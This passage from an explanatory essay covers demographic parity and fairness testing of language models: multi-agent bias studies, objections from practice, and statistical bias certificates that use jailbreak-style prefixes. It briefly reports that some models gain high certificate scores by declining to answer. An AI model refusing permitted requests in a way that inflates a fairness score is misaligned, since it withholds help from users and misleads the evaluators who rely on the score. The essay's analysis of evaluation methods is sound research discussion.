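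These results prove that testing the components isn't enough, but a fair system may still be possible. Dwork and Ilvento's simple repair for competing ads is to choose one advertiser at random for each person, with the same odds for everyone, and let only that advertiser decide whether to show its ad. If the choice is a fair coin flip, the job ad reaches 25 percent of both women and men. However, more ad slots stay empty, and the share of women who see either ad falls from 80 to 55 percent.

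Parity survives further processing if two prompts produce the same distribution of complete texts. Dwork and colleagues' post-processing property then guarantees that any later program that sees only the text will treat the two prompts equally. Matching sentiment scores alone does not guarantee this.

In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) built and tested 20 systems, each with three language models that discussed a case until they agreed, for example on whether a person earned over \$50,000. They compared several kinds of accuracy and error between women and men but did not measure demographic parity.

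In one system, the three models had accuracy gaps of 0.108 to 0.115 on their own and about 0.135 together. In another, the models had gaps of 0.095 to 0.109 on their own, which fell to 0.077 when they worked together under one of two discussion formats. The accuracy gap fell by a median of 3 percent for income and 8 percent for credit risk. Madigan and colleagues conclude that developers must test the whole system, which is sound advice whatever the size of the effect. Their individual examples are less certain because the income test used only 488 people, giving each gap a standard error of roughly 0.04, although testing every system on the same people makes comparisons between systems somewhat more precise. According to *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), little is known about whether exchanges between models generally strengthen or weaken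 the individual models' bias.

### The arguments from practice

Anthis and colleagues argue that developers can't realistically make a language model unaware of sensitive attributes. Models can infer people's personal characteristics from their Reddit profiles, and deleting the clues damages the text. In the paper's example, Alice "grew up in Portugal", so she has an easy time on a trip to South America. If a developer replaces "Portugal" with "a country", the reader can no longer tell that speaking Portuguese helped her in Brazil.

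This is a strong argument against fairness through unawareness but a weak one against parity, because a model can infer a user's gender and still give women and men the same advice.

Different uses also have conflicting requirements. A lender may want a model to ignore gender, but someone drafting an email about sexism at work needs the model to understand gender. Anthis and colleagues argue that removing every sensitive attribute from a model would leave it with too little information to be useful, and that developers can't remove an association precisely enough to affect only one task.

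The second claim is about the limits of current methods, which can improve. A model reads the task in the prompt, so in principle it could learn to ignore gender in a loan application and use it in a question about medication. The training experiments in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* partly achieved this, although the models' yes-or-no decisions became less equal.

The number of cases is another obstacle. Five attributes with four groups each form $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations. Testing every combination in 100 uses, with 1,000 texts per test, would take about 100 million texts, which is expensive but possible. People also keep finding new uses that no earlier test covers, and this problem is more lasting.

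Parity has no definite meaning for a general-purpose model until someone specifies what to compare, so until then the model neither satisfies nor violates it. Anthis and colleagues point out that a training corpus isn't a table of people, so it doesn't identify a target population. Most requests also involve no decision, and Zheng and colleagues showed that the usual criteria don't supply a target when a prompt names no group.

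Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, goes further and argues that harmful bias is an inevitable result of how these models are designed. This claim is broader than the claim that parity fails, because a model that insults every group equally could satisfy parity and still be harmful.

### Guarantees for a single use

Anthis and colleagues still recommend testing models in specific contexts, which removes much of the difficulty. If a bank asks a model for a yes or no on each loan application, the decisions can be counted and the applicants are the population. With about 770 randomly chosen applicants from each group, the bank can estimate the disparity in approval rates to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence.

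*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) treats the language model as a classifier with two possible outcomes, applied to two groups. It estimates demographic parity from questions and answers alone, so the auditor needs no access to the model's internals. For ordinary classifiers, researchers can build the guarantee into training. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) derives limits on how unfair a trained classifier can be on new cases from the same population, so the classifier has guarantees for both accuracy and fairness.

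A parity guarantee for generated text needs more specification. For invented profiles, Okanović and colleagues fix a reference population, a causal diagram and the permitted effects before the model writes anything. Anyone relying on such a guarantee has to keep to the same use, because Lum and colleagues found that results for one writing task don't reliably carry over to another.

### How a bias certificate works

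Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, offer a guarantee for a stated distribution of prompts. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose prompts that differ only in the group they name, such as two requests to complete a sentence about a profession, one for a man and one for a woman.
2. Draw a random prefix and place it before both prompts. The prefixes range from meaningless strings to altered jailbreaks, which are instructions that people write to get around a model's safety training.
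3. Have the model answer both prompts, and use a program called a bias detector to label the pair of answers as biased or unbiased.
4. Repeat this with 50 independent prefixes and calculate a 95 percent confidence interval for the probability of an unbiased result.

If $\Delta$ is the distribution of prompt sets, $L$ the model and $D$ the detector, which returns 0 for "unbiased", the certificate estimates

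$$\Pr_{(P_1,\dots,P_s) \sim \Delta}\left[D(L(P_1),\dots,L(P_s)) = 0\right]$$

The interval comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities. If all 50 results are unbiased, the lower limit is the value of $p$ at which such a run has a probability of 2.5 percent. Solving $p^{50} = 0.025$ gives $p \approx 0.93$, so the lower limit from 50 samples can never exceed about 93 percent. A lower limit of 99 percent requires about 370 unbiased results in a row, and 99.9 percent requires about 3,700. With 45 unbiased results out of 50, the interval runs from 78 to 97 percent.

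Chaudhary and colleagues certified nine models on 250 prompt pairs about gender and 48 about race. The table shows the average limits for five of the models with the altered jailbreaks.

| Model | Unbiased without a prefix, gender | Certified range, gender | Certified range, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.93–1.00 |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 0.80–0.96 | 0.93–1.00 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 0.60–0.83 | 0.73–0.93 |
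| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 0.44–0.67 | 0.66–0.88 |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 0.22–0.42 | 0.85–0.99 |

These models are now obsolete, but their results still show why the prompt distribution matters. The five models perform almost identically on the ordinary gender prompts, but with the jailbreaks, Mistral goes from the best result to the worst.

### What the certificate leaves out

Each certificate covers one model, one pair of prompts, one distribution of prefixes and one detector, so it doesn't apply to prompts outside the distribution or to a later version of the model. The 95 percent confidence also applies to each certificate separately, so up to about 12 of 250 certificates could be expected to miss the true probability.

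The method excludes prompts where the group should affect the answer, so it can't detect a model that wrongly gives everyone the same medical advice. A model can also get a high certificate by declining to answer, because a refusal usually counts as unbiased. GPT-4, Claude and Llama did this in several cases.

The detector also makes mistakes. When three people judged each of 490 pairs of answers about gender, the detector agreed with the majority on 76 percent of the pairs. Of the pairs it flagged as biased, 93 percent were biased according to the majority, but it found only half of the pairs that the majority considered biased. If it flags 10 percent of pairs and these error rates apply, the real share of biased pairs is about $0.10 \times 0.93 / 0.50$, or 19 percent. A confidence interval accounts for the limited number of samples but not for the detector's errors.

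A certificate of unbiased pairs also differs from a certificate of parity. Suppose a model writes a hostile text 10 percent of the time, whichever gender the prompt names. Its outputs satisfy strong demographic parity. But in $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 18$ percent of pairs, exactly one text is hostile, so a detector that looks for such pairs would give the model a score of only about 0.82. Comparing these pairs with two answers to the same prompt, or with the paraphrases that Yang and colleagues recommend, would show that the group word isn't the cause.

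A high score is more informative. Let $X$ be 1 if the text about the woman is hostile and 0 otherwise, and let $Y$ be the same for the man. Then

$$|P(X=1) - P(Y=1)| \le P(X \ne Y)$$

because the two rates can differ only through pairs in which exactly one text is hostile. If a detector caught every such pair and flagged none in 50 samples, the certificate would limit the demographic disparity in hostile texts to about 0.07 for that distribution of prompts. The actual detector misses too much for this conclusion to hold.

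Even with a perfect detector, a lower limit of 0.93 would allow 70,000 biased pairs in a million. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lumos* that some failures are inevitable with so many possible prompts, so a practical guarantee has to be statistical. Lumos is a programming language in which users define their own prompt distributions, including multi-turn conversations and prompts with images. This makes it easier to certify a new use, but the user still has to choose prompts that resemble that use.

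### Standards for developers

Outside auditors often can't choose representative prompts because they don't know what users ask. Anthis and colleagues therefore want companies that deploy language models to share information about actual usage and how their systems respond to real prompts. They also want developers to involve users, policymakers and other affected people in the design. Eloundou and colleagues' study of user names shows that a company can test its models on real chats, but outsiders can't repeat it without access to those chats.

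A standard could require developers to publish the population, prompts, scorer, model version and margin of error behind any claim of parity. It could also require them to test the complete product, since the composition results show that testing its parts isn't enough. For a bank's loan assistant, that means counting the final approvals, including any that a human officer changes.

Anthis and colleagues suggest using AI to write and judge tests for the many uses that people can't check by hand. They warn that this could produce "bias all the way down", because an AI judge may share the blind spots of the model it evaluates.
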